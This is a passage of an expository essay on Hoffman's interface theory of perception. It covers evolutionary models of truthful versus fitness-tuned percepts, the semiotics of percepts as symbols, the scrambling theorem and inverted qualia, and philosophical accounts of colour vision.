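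If the frog has only two colours, it can use one for the two middle pools and the other for the two extremes. Each pair has a weight of (1/4 × 1/4)/(1/2) = 1/8, so the risk of this interface is 8/8 + 50/8 = 7.25. Using one colour for the two fresher pools and the other for the two saltier ones would preserve order, but the values of D would then be 58 and 52, and the risk would be higher, at 13.75.

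With a third colour, the frog does best to tell the fresh pool from the very salty one, which reduces the risk to 1. A fourth colour would separate the middle pools and reduce the risk to zero. If the frog only laid eggs, two colours would be enough to reach zero risk, but the second goal makes the third and fourth colours useful.

The general proof follows from the formula. No term can be negative, and a pair that shares a percept adds a positive amount whenever some task treats its two states differently. The risk is therefore zero exactly when the creature merges only states that all its tasks treat alike, a condition Dalla Riva calls ecological veridicality. If some pools are muddy but mud makes no difference to any of the frog's tasks, selection neither favors nor penalizes the ability to see mud. Adding a task can add to the distinctions a creature needs but can't remove any.

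The proof holds only if a creature has enough percepts to make all the necessary distinctions. With fewer percepts, the best strategy keeps the distinctions that matter most, as the frog does with two or three colours. Dalla Riva also shows that selection moves a very large population with rare mutations towards the best strategy that mutations can reach, which may not be the best one possible.

He differs from Hoffman on creatures with one task. If there are enough percepts, a truthful creature and an interface creature both reach zero risk, so selection favours neither. The truthful creature loses only if it has too few percepts or if its extra percepts use up resources. This agrees with the earlier games, in which the truthful player won when information took no resources to gather.

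The proof's main weakness as a model of animal life is that its creatures are rewarded for good estimates, whereas animals gain fitness from good choices. A frog that only has to accept or reject a pool gains nothing from knowing whether the pool is worth 6 points or 10 if it would accept both. Dalla Riva's creature does worse when it confuses the two. Under the theorem, a distinction will therefore sometimes matter even though it would never change what an animal does.

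Simulations with 11 amounts and 11 percepts show how much detail evolution might keep in practice. When Dalla Riva used tasks that made every pair of amounts roughly equally different, about 63% of the creatures evolved to distinguish all 11. With single-peaked payoffs like those in the Yale simulations, almost none did. Neighbouring amounts have nearly the same payoff under such curves, so mutations destroy the distinction between them faster than selection can restore it. These creatures still had a low risk because the amounts they confused were almost equally useful. Increasing the number of tasks per generation made hardly any difference.

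### One bit or one and a half

How much a creature can do with its percepts depends on more than the number of bits they carry. A November 2026 enumeration by Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues used four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and compared ways of grouping them into percepts. The three tasks were to name the left digit, name the right digit, and say whether the two digits differ. A creature with one bit could name the left digit perfectly, while another with 1.5 bits sometimes failed. In 12 of the 207 comparisons between groupings with different numbers of percepts, the one with fewer percepts solved the task perfectly while the other made mistakes.

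The table gives the accuracy of four of these groupings when the creature uses the best response for each task. The last column is the average over the three tasks.

| Grouping | Bits kept | Left digit | Right digit | Digits differ? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 with 01; 10 with 11 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 00, 01 and 10 together; 11 alone | 0.81 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 00 with 10; 01 and 11 alone | 1.5 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 83% |
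| All separate | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The one-bit creature that always gets the left digit right can only guess at the other two tasks. If it has to do all three, it does worse than a creature with 0.81 bits. A creature must distinguish all four states to always get the first two tasks right, since every pair of states differs in at least one digit. This is a small, exact example of Dalla Riva's result.

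A truthful creature also has to know what its goal is. When Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues gave a new task to a creature that distinguished all four states, but kept its responses the same, it always fell short of the best possible score. The creatures in the Yale simulations avoid this problem because they know the current payoff function and immediately respond in the best way. An animal that had to learn its payoffs slowly would gain less from accurate percepts.

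The third task also illustrates an argument by the philosopher Manolo Martínez, whose 2019 paper *Usefulness drives representations to truth* presents what he calls a family of counterexamples to Hoffman's theory. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues link his paper to information that is useful only when a creature combines several signals. Suppose a creature sees the left digit and hears the right one, and gains a point if it can say whether they differ. It can't learn anything about the correct answer from either digit alone. It therefore can't tune each sense separately to what is useful, and has to register both digits to work out the answer. After that, it needs to keep only the answer. Examples like this are good evidence that the early stages of perception are truthful, but weaker evidence that the resulting experience is.

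### Distinctions without order

Hoffman's thesis is about the relations among percepts, and the results on many goals show less about those relations than they seem to. Dalla Riva's formula depends only on which states share a percept, so swapping percepts doesn't change the risk. The frog with four colours would do equally well if the pools, from fresh to very salty, looked red, yellow, green and blue or green, red, blue and yellow. All 24 ways of assigning the colours to the four pools keep the pools distinct, but if the colours have a rank, only two preserve the order of saltiness, one of them in reverse.

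Dalla Riva calls any one-to-one map fully veridical. Hoffman's models also require a veridical map to preserve the world's structure, and most one-to-one maps don't. Hoffman could therefore accept the theorem and say that our percepts keep many distinctions while their relations to one another match nothing in the world. But he could no longer say that a creature with a one-to-one map has lost almost all its knowledge of the world, because it always knows exactly which pool it is looking at and could in principle work out the order from that.

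The Yale simulations come closer to testing order, but they can't separate order from grouping. With two colours, a strategy preserves order whenever each colour covers an unbroken range of amounts. With three, low amounts could look green, medium ones red and high ones yellow. Each colour would cover an unbroken range, but whether the strategy preserves order would depend on how the colours rank in the creature's experience. Berke and colleagues report that their results don't depend on the exact number of colours, but their test for more than two colours only checks whether each one covers an unbroken range.

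They acknowledge that their result also requires similar amounts to have similar payoffs. If payoffs were unrelated to the order of the amounts, they would expect every perceptual strategy to evolve equally often. They think perception requires this assumption, because a creature would have no reason to perceive a quantity unrelated to its fitness. Prakash and his co-authors would call that circular, since it assumes that payoffs follow the world's order. But Hoffman's own examples, the bell curve for water and the narrow safe range for oxygen, have smooth payoffs. The simulations show that his conclusion no longer holds when many different goals are added to those examples.

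Dalla Riva's theorem doesn't need smooth payoffs. The random payoffs that Prakash and colleagues use to make order improbable also make it more necessary to distinguish states. With 11 possible payoffs, the chance that two given states have the same payoff is 1/11 for one random task and 1/1,331 for all three of three random tasks. Eleven states form 55 pairs, so there is about a 4% chance that any pair ties in all three tasks. A creature with three random goals and enough percepts would almost certainly need to distinguish all 11 states, but it would have no reason to keep them in order.

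Real animals have to learn from a few examples, and their senses are noisy. Both facts might favour order. If similar pools looked similar, a frog that found larvae in a yellow pool could guess that a greenish-yellow one was also worth trying. And if it sometimes confused neighbouring colours, the mistake would usually be harmless. In the models, creatures already know what each percept is worth and never misperceive a state, so scrambled colours don't put them at a disadvantage. Both advantages of order again depend on similar states having similar payoffs.

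The argument from many goals also suggests that the interface theory might fit some creatures but not others. In his dispute with Marr, Hoffman asked why selection should have treated human vision differently from a frog's. One answer is that humans use their vision for many more purposes. Berke and colleagues list seventeen uses for a single tree branch, from fishing pole to drumstick, and concede that the interface theory may be right about animals with few goals, such as a dung beetle with its ball of dung. That is a considerable concession to Hoffman, but it falls well short of his claim, which covers all organisms.

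They also say that a creature whose perception has more dimensions than it has tasks can let each dimension specialise. Sweetness might be specialised in this way, since it mostly guides eating. Sight serves many activities, and *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* gives this as a reason to expect truthful models from it. Different felt qualities could therefore serve different numbers of goals, even within one person.

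### When it pays to misjudge payoffs

Other models suggest that creatures may benefit from being wrong about the payoffs themselves. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) describes simulated agents that act selfishly and rationally on the payoffs they perceive, while their perception of those payoffs evolves. In less competitive environments, the agents evolved to misperceive the payoffs in a way that made them cooperate.

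For example, suppose that an agent can give up one point to give its neighbour three. Each agent is better off keeping its point whatever the neighbour does, but each gains two points if both give and nothing if both keep. An agent that wrongly perceives giving as the more rewarding choice will give, and such agents can flourish if they mostly meet others like themselves. An agent that suddenly saw the true payoffs could earn more in the short term by exploiting its neighbours.

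*Evolving useful delusions* presents this as support for the interface theory and suggests that an individual's interface can benefit society as well as the individual. The simulations do support the general point that selection can favour false perceptions, though their agents play only one social game. They also support the remark by Prakash and his co-authors that percepts need not be truthful about fitness either. This makes them hard to use as support for the idea that perception is tuned to payoffs, since the successful agents misperceive payoffs. Their error is also about the value of an action, which is separate from the perception of physical objects. A person who overestimates the rewards of generosity can still see correctly who the neighbour is and how much food is on the table.

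## In what sense are qualia symbols?

The frog with four colours would do equally well if its colours were swapped, as long as each kind of pool still had its own colour. Hoffman builds this arbitrariness into his theory by calling percepts symbols. This creates a difficulty for him, because symbols can be accurate. The sentence "the soup is hot" can be true even though the sentence itself isn't hot. If the red we see in a tomato is a symbol, the fact that it resembles nothing in the tomato doesn't show that we see the tomato wrongly.

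### Symbols, icons and diagrams

In their 2015 reply to commentaries, Hoffman and colleagues call percepts both symbols and icons. When you and a friend look at a pair of dice, they write, the dice you experience are "the species-specific symbols you construct when interacting with that objective reality". They also call neurons symbols. In their answers to the philosophers Jonathan Cohen, Brian McLaughlin and E. J. Green, they use "icons" instead, and a visual experience of a car is a "perceptual icon". Under either name, the sign is a state of the perceiver's own mind that carries information about fitness. Hoffman and colleagues describe percepts as "evolved conventions" that help us survive.

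The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who developed a general theory of signs in the decades around 1900, gave "icon" and "symbol" different meanings. For Peirce, an icon stands for its object by resembling it, as a portrait does. An index has a real connection with its object, as smoke has with fire. A symbol depends on a habit or rule of interpretation, as the word "dog" does. Hoffman's icons are therefore symbols in Peirce's sense. The blue rectangle on a desktop does not resemble the file it opens, and the user has to know the rule. With percepts, evolution supplies the rule. A percept is also an index, because states of the world cause it, and Peirce allowed one sign to be of more than one kind.

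Peirce counted diagrams as icons, however, because their parts are related to one another in the same way as the parts of what they represent. A metro map doesn't look like a railway, but it shows the stations in the right order. In Hoffman's formal models, a veridical strategy gives a creature something like a diagram of the world. An interface can also be a diagram, but of consequences for fitness. Hoffman and colleagues say that for the creature searching for water, red is closer to yellow than to green because red territories are closer to yellow ones in their consequences for fitness. Hoffman's symbols are therefore less arbitrary than words, since "cat" and "car" look alike but mean unrelated things. His dispute with the standard view is largely about whether the relations among our percepts match relations in the world or only relations among fitness payoffs.

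### Helmholtz's signs

Hermann von Helmholtz argued long before Hoffman that sensations are signs. In an 1878 lecture he distinguished signs from images. An image must resemble its object in some respect, but a sign need not resemble it at all. Helmholtz required only that the same object, acting in the same circumstances, always produce the same sign, so different signs always indicate different causes.

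A strict interface strategy without noise meets that condition because it gives each world state exactly one percept. If the creature's colour changes from green to blue, something in the world has changed.

Helmholtz concluded that if signs recur whenever their causes do, then regular sequences of events produce regular sequences of signs, and we can discover the laws of nature without knowing what the causes are like in themselves. Strict interface percepts give this conclusion less support. Suppose a creature sees 30 and 70 units of water as green, 50 as blue and 90 as red, with yellow between green and red. If steady rain raises the water in two green territories, one at 30 units and the other at 70, the first turns blue and the second turns yellow, so the same sign followed by the same rain leads to different results. A creature with a good memory could still find the pattern, because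 a green that came after yellow turns blue and a green that came after blue turns yellow. It would then have worked out that the two greens are different, which its percepts hide. Helmholtz expected signs to track such regularities, but in Hoffman's theory they need to do so only as far as the creature's actions require.

### Can a symbol be false?

Cohen's main objection concerns a percept's content, which is the way it represents the world as being. A percept is veridical if the world is that way and in error if it isn't. Cohen calls it an "apparent truism" that nobody can judge whether something is veridical without first knowing its content. Hoffman and his co-authors never specify the content of any percept, so on Cohen's view they can't conclude that percepts are false.

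Hoffman and colleagues answer that logic and information theory work without content. A logician can reject the step from "p or q" to "p" without knowing what p and q are. They also claim that "p, and either not-p or q" is false whatever the letters stand for, but it is true whenever p and q are both true. If p is "it is raining" and q is "it is cold", the formula is true on a cold, wet day, so we need to know what the letters stand for and then check the weather. Some formulas are false in every case, such as "p and not-p", but nobody thinks that an ordinary percept contradicts itself.

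Information theory looks more promising, because it measures how much a signal reveals about its source without asking what the signal means. The authors claim that their evolutionary games push perception "in the direction of carrying no information about the state of the world". A channel that carries no information about the world carries no true information about it either. Their own water example doesn't bear this out. Suppose that all amounts of water are equally common and that each of the four colours covers a quarter of them. The information then comes to:

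| | Colours that follow the amount | Colours that follow the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the amount of water | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Information about the payoff | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Both creatures use four colours to divide the possible amounts into four equal groups, which takes two bits. The interface creature is bad at guessing the amount, but when it sees red it can rule out three quarters of the possibilities, just as the other creature can. Its advantage is that its colours also indicate the payoff as precisely as four colours can.

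The result holds more widely. For a given creature, condition and action, the payoff depends only on the world state, so any information a percept carries about the payoff also narrows down the world state. A percept with no information about the world would have none about fitness, and it would be useless. Selection can favour one kind of information about the world over another, but this is a weaker claim than the one the authors make.

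Measuring how much information a signal carries doesn't tell us whether it is true. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high carries as much information as an accurate one, though every reading is wrong. We can call the readings wrong only if we know that the number is supposed to be the temperature.

Cohen suggested that, in Hoffman's favourite examples, a dragonfly's percept might represent horizontally polarised light at a certain place, and a jewel beetle's might represent a glossy, dimpled, brown surface. On these readings both animals see correctly, even when the dragonfly is over a tombstone and the beetle is on a bottle. The table compares Cohen's reading of the beetle's percept with some alternatives, on the ordinary assumption that beetles and bottles exist.

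| What the male's percept might mean | When he sees a female | When he sees a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Here is a glossy, dimpled, brown surface | True | True |
| Here is a female | True | False |
| Mating here can produce offspring | True | False |
| Mate with this! | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |

Hoffman and his co-authors reject Cohen's reading because, they say, evolutionary theory implies that the world almost surely contains no surfaces, dimples or polarised light. They also reject every theory on which the colour or shape in an experience represents something else as having that same colour or shape, and they think philosophers must analyse perceptual content afresh.

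But the verdict that percepts are false applies only to percepts that attribute their own look to the world, as a portrait with the wrong nose attributes that nose to the sitter. Symbols don't do this, so if percepts are symbols, the verdict applies to very few of them. The red of a tomato might mean "ripe" or "reflects mostly long-wave light", and nothing in the evolutionary argument shows that the redness would have to resemble either condition for the percept to be correct. Hoffman's claim that percepts are false therefore requires them to work like pictures, which conflicts with his claim that they are symbols and so work like words.

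Hoffman could consistently hold that the mistake lies in our beliefs about percepts. He and his colleagues come close to saying this when they write that our mistake is to "reify" the conventions of our species, that is, to treat them as things in the world. Someone who thinks that the file inside the computer is blue is mistaken, but the icon doesn't mislead anyone who knows how desktops work. On this reading, "our percepts are not veridical" means only that they don't preserve the world's structure, which leaves open whether they are usually correct.

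### Is "this is fit to eat" a truth about the world?

The interface theory's account of content supports that possibility. On this account, a desktop icon means roughly that clicking here will open a certain photo and that dragging the icon there will delete it. These are predictions, which can be true or false. The matching content for the beetle, in the third row of the table, is "mating here can produce offspring", which is normally true but false of a bottle. This fits Hoffman's redefinition of an illusion as an unadaptive percept. Ordinary percepts would then be true most of the time and illusions would be the exceptions, much as textbooks describe them.

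The authors also write that the contents of percepts are about "what to do to survive". If this makes a percept an instruction, as in the last row, it can be good or bad advice but can't be true or false. It would then be a mistake to call perception either veridical or non-veridical in Cohen's sense.

The winning creatures in the simulations see colours that track payoffs, so Cohen took the payoffs to be the contents of their percepts and concluded that those percepts were accurate. Hoffman and colleagues reply that a payoff is a relation between a creature and the world, not a state of the world, so it disappears if the creature does.

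Whether a key fits a lock also depends on two things, and it is a fact that the key fits even though it would stop fitting if someone melted the lock. The authors' own example is chocolate, which is poisonous to cats and safe for humans. That was true before anyone knew it, and a cat that eats chocolate will be ill whatever it perceives. So "this is fit for me to eat" can be true or false of a piece of food, and which it is depends on both the food and the eater, but not on the eater's perceiving the food.

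In *Interface Theory vs Gibson*, Wilson (2021), a psychologist in the tradition of James Gibson, argues that usefulness can be a property of the object. He treats affordances, the actions an object allows, as dispositions. A mug is graspable with no hand near it, just as sugar in a dry jar is soluble. If such properties are part of the world, a creature that perceives them perceives both the truth and the payoff, and Wilson expects it to survive Hoffman's simulations. But payoffs change more easily than affordances. Beef remains edible for a cheetah that is too full to benefit from it, so a creature that perceived only affordances would need to sense its own condition separately.

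Hoffman and colleagues concede that there is a sense in which percepts are accurate about fitness, though they call it "quite alien" to current philosophical theories. They write that fitness has no colour or gloss and isn't located anywhere, so a percept of a glossy brown bottle can't be a veridical representation of it. They are again testing for resemblance, and the soup sentence would fail that test too.

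### The car and the symbol for the car

In their commentary on whether icons are sense-data, McLaughlin and Green object that Hoffman and his co-authors fail to distinguish an experience from what it is an experience of. They might want to buy your car, they write, but "I certainly don't want to buy my perception of your car." It is easy to distinguish a symbol from what it stands for. The English word "London" and the French word "Londres" name the same city, and two people's percepts could likewise be two symbols for the same car.

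Hoffman and his co-authors use "car" for the percept, so part of the disagreement is about words. If "car" refers to the symbol, the car stops existing when I close my eyes. If it refers to whatever the symbol stands for, the car is still in the driveway even if we are badly wrong about its nature, just as people who thought whales were fish still had true beliefs about where the whales were.

McLaughlin and Green then pose a dilemma. If we are aware of icons, and icons are mental, then icons are private objects of awareness, which is what sense-data were supposed to be. If we aren't aware of them, it is unclear what part they play in perception. Hoffman and colleagues borrow an answer from the philosopher John Searle, who separates two meanings of "aware of". We are aware of a snake as an object. We are aware of a visual experience only in the sense that having the experience is being aware,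 so it needs no further inner object. That answer avoids sense-data but makes Hoffman's comparison with a desktop less exact. A computer user sees the icon on the screen and uses it to reach the file. If percepts are like Searle's experiences, we don't look at them, and it is more natural to say that we see things by means of them.

### How do the symbols get their meaning?

The symbols in a computer program get their meanings from the people who write and use it. Percepts have no outside users, and since the 1980s cognitive scientists have called the question of where mental symbols get their meaning the symbol grounding problem. Wilson thinks the interface theory has this problem too, because it is far less radical than it looks. It shares most psychologists' assumption that the mind builds inner representations by inference from physical stimuli, and states that assumption unusually clearly.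 If so, its surprising results apply only to psychology that makes the same assumption.

According to Wilson, a representation is grounded only if a lawful link connects it to what it represents. He finds no such link in interface percepts, because they can take any form that increases fitness. He regards the perception-decision-action loop, in which a creature learns which actions lead to better percepts, as a serious attempt to solve this problem. But he asks what makes one percept better than another. If the creature has to judge its percepts, the process that judges them needs grounded symbols of its own, which leads to an infinite regress.

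The regress isn't as damaging as Wilson suggests. An individual creature does need some inner signal of success, such as the easing of thirst, but natural selection can supply it without any judge. Creatures for whom easing thirst felt like failure drank too little and died. In demanding a lawful link, Wilson also confuses the form of a sign with its connection to the world. A fire alarm could be a bell, a siren or a flashing light, so its form is arbitrary, but smoke sets it off by physical law. Likewise, a perceptual strategy is a fixed map from world states to percepts, and only the pairing of percepts with states is arbitrary.

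The loop does not settle what a symbol means. Red might mean "too little or too much water", "low payoff" or "go away". These occur together in the creature's life, so it learns the same rule whichever is correct. In the example of the walking creature and the sluice, quite different worlds produced identical percepts and actions. Hoffman's theory therefore explains how a symbol gets its use but does little to determine what it refers to. Rival theories of representation have trouble with the same question. A detector in the frog's visual system responds to flies and to small dark pellets, and nothing in the frog's behaviour settles whether the detector's signal means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". The question is harder for Hoffman because he also denies that there are flies and pellets, independent of perception, for the signal to refer to.

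Wilson raises a related problem with an example from Michael Turvey and his colleagues. For a marsh periwinkle, a kind of snail, a plant stem is sometimes something to climb and sometimes an obstacle. If the snail's percept only signals "stem", the snail can't tell which it is now. Hoffman's model can deal with this if the snail also has another percept, such as the feel of rising water, and bases its decisions on both. Wilson's preferred answer is that the light around the snail carries information about climbability itself, so the snail needn't interpret anything. That requires a law connecting patterns of light with what the snail can do. Wilson holds that such laws can be local. On this view, polarised light means a place to lay eggs within the dragonfly's usual surroundings, but not where people have put up polished tombstones, which also polarise light.

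### Scrambled colours

None of this explains why a symbol should feel like anything. In his commentary, Matthew Schlesinger said that the 2015 article does not discuss qualia, and suggested that the qualities of experience might simply consist in perceiving the regular links between actions and percepts. Hoffman and colleagues wrote that they substantially agreed with each of his points, but agreeing with this suggestion would be hard to reconcile with a theorem Hoffman had published nine years earlier.

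The theorem concerns an old puzzle that philosophers call spectrum inversion. Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Each man would still call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and would sort flowers as well as anyone. The puzzle matters to functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Hoffman's entry in The Encyclopedia of Perception, *Computer Consciousness* (2009), distinguishes two versions. Reductive functionalists say that seeing red is the same thing as being in a state with certain causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Nonreductive functionalists say that these relations give rise to the experience but are not identical with it. Both conclude that two people with the same organisation must have the same experiences.

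Hoffman's 2006 paper *The scrambling theorem* goes further than Locke by covering any one-to-one scrambling of the colours, not only an exchange of opposites. For example, the experiences of two people, Ana and Ben, might differ as follows.

| Object | Ana's experience | Ben's experience | What both call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Red | Yellow | "Red" |
| Lemon | Yellow | Green | "Yellow" |
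| Cucumber | Green | Red | "Green" |

In the notation of the perception-decision-action loop, the reasoning takes only a few lines. Let P be Ana's map from world states to colour experiences and D her map from experiences to actions. Let π be any scrambling that pairs each experience with exactly one experience, and let π⁻¹ undo it. Give Ben these maps:

P′(w) = π(P(w)) and D′(x) = D(π⁻¹(x))

Ben's perception applies the scrambling, and his decisions undo it. His action in world state w is therefore

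D′(P′(w)) = D(π⁻¹(π(P(w)))) = D(P(w))

which is Ana's action in the same state. The same trick works for relations. Let Ben judge two of his experiences to be similar exactly when Ana would judge the unscrambled pair to be similar. Both of them will then say that a lemon is more like a cucumber than a tomato is, although Ana is comparing yellow with green and Ben is comparing green with red. No test of behaviour can separate them, and every functional relation in Ana has a counterpart in Ben.

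Hoffman concludes that conscious experiences are not identical with functional relations, since Ana and Ben share all the relations but differ in their experiences. The paper leaves open whether functional relations help cause experiences. Functionalists who say that functional relations help cause experiences need a causal theory with precise predictions, and they can't avoid this requirement by saying that the two are identical.

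Its conclusion is narrower than the one in Hoffman's encyclopedia entry, which says that if spectrum inversion were possible, functionalism of both kinds would be false. A logically possible scrambling may still never happen, because the laws of nature could tie each kind of organisation to one kind of experience. The philosopher David Chalmers defends such a law. According to *A dualist theory of experience*, he holds that duplicating a person's detailed functional organisation duplicates her experience in every world with our laws, even if inverted duplicates are possible in some other sense. Chalmers argues for this, in a way the theorem doesn't affect, by imagining one duplicate gradually turning into the other while the organisation stays the same. If their experiences differed, the person's experience would change drastically while she went on sincerely reporting that nothing had changed,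 which he finds very hard to believe of someone who introspects well.

### Uneven colours

A common reply to Locke is that our colours are too uneven to swap without anyone noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* sets out the evidence. Yellows are most vivid at a higher lightness than blues are. If someone had blue and yellow exchanged from birth, along with all the other opposites, but otherwise judged colours normally, she would say that the most vivid "blues" are lighter than the most vivid "yellows", and we would notice. There are also more distinguishable steps between blue and red than between yellow and green, so exchanging opposites would merge some different shades. Dark yellow looks brown, while dark blue still looks blue.

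Stephen Palmer proposed three better swaps. One exchanges red with green, another exchanges blue with yellow and black with white, and the third does both. They solve the problem of the light yellows, but some other asymmetries remain. *Explaining Colour Phenomenology* concludes that there seem to be enough of them to rule out any systematic inversion. It also explains one of them, that yellow looks lighter than red, by noting that yellow light lies near the middle of the visible spectrum, where our response to light and dark is strongest. Because yellow's lightness follows from how the eye responds to light, it is less arbitrary than the shape of a word.

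To find a cleaner case, Sydney Shoemaker considered people who see only black, white and grey, for whom light and dark might be swapped. Ned Block pointed out that other creatures could have more symmetrical colours than ours. Suppose that a creature sees four evenly spaced greys. They can be put in 24 different orders, but only the original order and its reverse keep every neighbouring pair together. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) states the general point mathematically. It describes colour experiences as labelled points in a space whose structure comes from relations that people can compare, such as how different two colours look and how colours mix. We can relabel the points only in ways that preserve those relations.

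Hoffman's theorem avoids this objection because it doesn't rely on symmetry. A person whose experiences have been exchanged can be detected only if her similarity judgements still depend on her experiences in the usual way. Ben's don't, because the scrambling also changes how his judgements depend on his experiences. He calls the lemon lighter than the tomato, as Ana does, whatever his experiences are like.

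The unevenness of colour also raises the question of whether the table names Ben's experiences correctly. His "green" seems to him more like his "red" than his "yellow" does, and he treats his "yellow" as the colour of warnings and blood. If looking orange consists partly in lying between red and yellow, nothing can look orange without lying there. If the same holds for every colour, Ben's experience of the tomato is red, and we have misnamed it. Kalderon and Hilbert (2000) take a position of this kind in *Color and the Inverted Spectrum*. They explain what it is like to see a colour by the content of the perception, and that content by its role. They conclude that any possible version of the inverted spectrum argument is unsound.

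Suppose we carved all the bishops in a chess set to look like knights and all the knights to look like bishops, but let each piece move as before. We could play exactly the same games. Whether we had swapped the bishops and knights or only their shapes would depend on whether a bishop is a shape or a way of moving. The algebra in Hoffman's proof is correct, but the proof assumes that experiences keep their identity when all their relations change. This treats experiences like the carved shapes, while a reductive functionalist thinks they are like the moves. The theorem shows what follows if qualities are separate from roles, but it gives a functionalist no new reason to believe that they are. Hoffman can fairly say that most people, when they attend to a patch of red, seem to find more there than its place among the other colours.

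If he is right about that, his own theory faces a difficulty. Natural selection acts on what creatures do, and Ana and Ben do the same things. Selection can therefore shape which differences a creature notices and how it responds to them, but not which quality goes with which response. Experiments can show that payoffs affect how well people tell things apart. In Brian Marion's 2013 dissertation, which Hoffman and colleagues cite, people who earned more for telling shades of blue apart than shades of red improved more on the blues. Neither this experiment nor the evolutionary games can explain why blue looks as it does. Nor can they explain why an injury hurts, since a creature with scrambled qualia might feel a pleasant warmth instead and pull its hand away just as fast.

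The same choice affects what it means for percepts to preserve the order of the world. The ranking of the water creature's colours could depend on how it uses them, for instance which territories it compares and which colours it confuses. Selection can shape this kind of ranking, and it would be the same for Ben's colours as for Ana's. Or the ranking could lie in the felt qualities themselves, as when one sound seems louder than another. By the theorem, that ranking could be scrambled without changing the creature's behaviour, so no simulation of competing creatures could show whether evolution favours an accurate ranking.

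## How does the theory compare with philosophical accounts of colour?

Hoffman's scrambling theorem implies that two people could behave identically even if red looks different to each of them. Philosophers of colour usually start with the object instead. They ask which property of a tomato we see when it looks red, and whether the tomato really has that property. Some answer that redness is a way of reflecting light, others that it is a power to affect us, and others that nothing is red. Hoffman agrees with part of almost every answer, but unlike nearly all of these philosophers, he denies that the tomato exists apart from our percepts.

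### What any account has to explain

Human colour vision begins with three types of cone, the receptor cells in the retina that work in good light. L cones respond best to long wavelengths, M cones to medium ones and S cones to short ones. Each type responds to a broad band, and the strength of its response doesn't show which wavelengths produced it. Our information about the colour of a small patch therefore consists of three numbers. Physically different surfaces can produce the same three numbers, and such surfaces are called metamers.

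For simplicity, suppose the spectrum has only four bands and the light is equally strong in each. The table shows how sensitive each cone type is to each band and what share of the light in that band each of two surfaces reflects.

| | Blue band | Green band | Yellow band | Red band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S cones | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M cones | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| L cones | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Surface A reflects | 20% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
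| Surface B reflects | 25% | 30% | 65% | 40% |

The S cones' response to surface A is 4 × 20 + 1 × 50 = 130, and their response to surface B is 4 × 25 + 1 × 30 = 130. The M cones give 340 for both surfaces and the L cones give 440, so A and B look exactly alike. But under a lamp with twice as much red light, the L cones give 620 for A and 560 for B, so the surfaces no longer match. Two surfaces are therefore metamers only for a certain kind of eye under a certain light. Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, mention reasons to think that metamers are uncommon among natural objects, though modern dyes and paints produce many near matches.

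The visual system then compares the cones' responses. In a simplified version of opponent-process theory, the standard account of this stage, one signal, L − M, makes things look reddish when it is positive and greenish when it is negative. Another, (L + M) − S, makes things look yellowish when it is positive and bluish when it is negative. This explains why we see reddish yellows but never reddish greens. It also allows for "unique" hues, such as a red that is neither yellowish nor bluish, which appears when the first signal is positive and the second is zero. Webster writes in *Color Vision* that the two-stage model remains central to colour theory, but that scientists still understand poorly how the stages work. The philosopher Wayne Wright has argued from recent experiments that the unique hues don't organise our other colours as theorists long assumed.

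An object's surroundings also affect its colour. In scenes with several colours, the light that reaches the eye from an object doesn't fully determine the colour we see (Shevell and Kingdom 2008). For example, we see an object as brown only when something lighter is in view, and the same object looks orange against a dark background.

Objects also look roughly the same colour when the lighting changes, partly because we use the whole scene. This is called colour constancy. Suppose a tomato reflects 60% of the red light that falls on it and a sheet of paper reflects 90%. If the red light doubles from 100 units to 200, the tomato sends 120 units to the eye instead of 60, and the paper sends 180 instead of 90. The tomato still sends two thirds as much as the paper, so a visual system that uses such ratios can discount the lighting.

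The same light can look different in colour to different people with normal colour vision. In the 1960s, Leo Hurvich and his colleagues asked 50 people to find the green that was neither bluish nor yellowish, and the answers ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. A light 15 nanometres from a person's own choice looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. Pigments in the eye cause much of this variation, and a common genetic difference in the L cones causes some of it. Purple things also begin to look redder as the lens yellows with age. The differences between species are much larger, since some animals have two types of colour receptor and others have four or five.

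### Gred and byellue berries

In *#interfacetheory*, the psychologist Lewandowsky (2015) illustrates Hoffman's theory with a world where red and green berries are nutritious and blue and yellow ones make you sick. He says the theory predicts that a creature there would evolve to see only two colours, which he calls "gred" and "byellue".

The example suits the theory because the good and bad berries alternate when we arrange them by the wavelengths they mostly reflect, in the order blue, green, yellow, red. Suppose that a creature meets the four kinds equally often, gains 10 points from eating a good berry and loses 10 from eating a bad one, and eats a berry whenever berries of that colour gain it points on average.

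| What the creature can tell apart | Points per four berries |
|---|---|
| Blue and green from yellow and red | 0 |
| Blue from the rest | 10 |
| Red from the rest | 10 |
| Red and green from blue and yellow | 20 |
| All four | 20 |

A creature that sees only gred and byellue does twice as well as any two-colour creature whose colours follow the order of the spectrum, but no better than a creature that sees all four colours. The prediction therefore holds only if seeing extra colours uses up resources, as in the earlier evolutionary games, and the creature has no other use for the difference between red and green. If red berries grow among green leaves, for instance, a creature that sees both as gred will have trouble finding the berries.

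An eye like ours could produce these percepts. Red berries make the L − M signal positive, green ones make it negative, and pure blue and yellow ones leave it near zero. A visual system that kept the size of the signal but dropped its sign would see the red and green berries as alike. Its cones would still respond differently to them, so the difference would be lost later in processing. Philosophers of colour would disagree about whether a creature with this visual system sees the berries wrongly.

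### Colours as ways of reflecting light

Byrne and Hilbert are reflectance physicalists. They look for a property of surfaces that stays the same when the lighting changes and that a visual system could work out from three cone responses. The best candidate is reflectance, the proportion of light that a surface would reflect at each wavelength. On this view, a tomato seems to keep its colour when we bring it in from the garden because its reflectance hasn't changed, and it is still red in a closed refrigerator, as most people believe.

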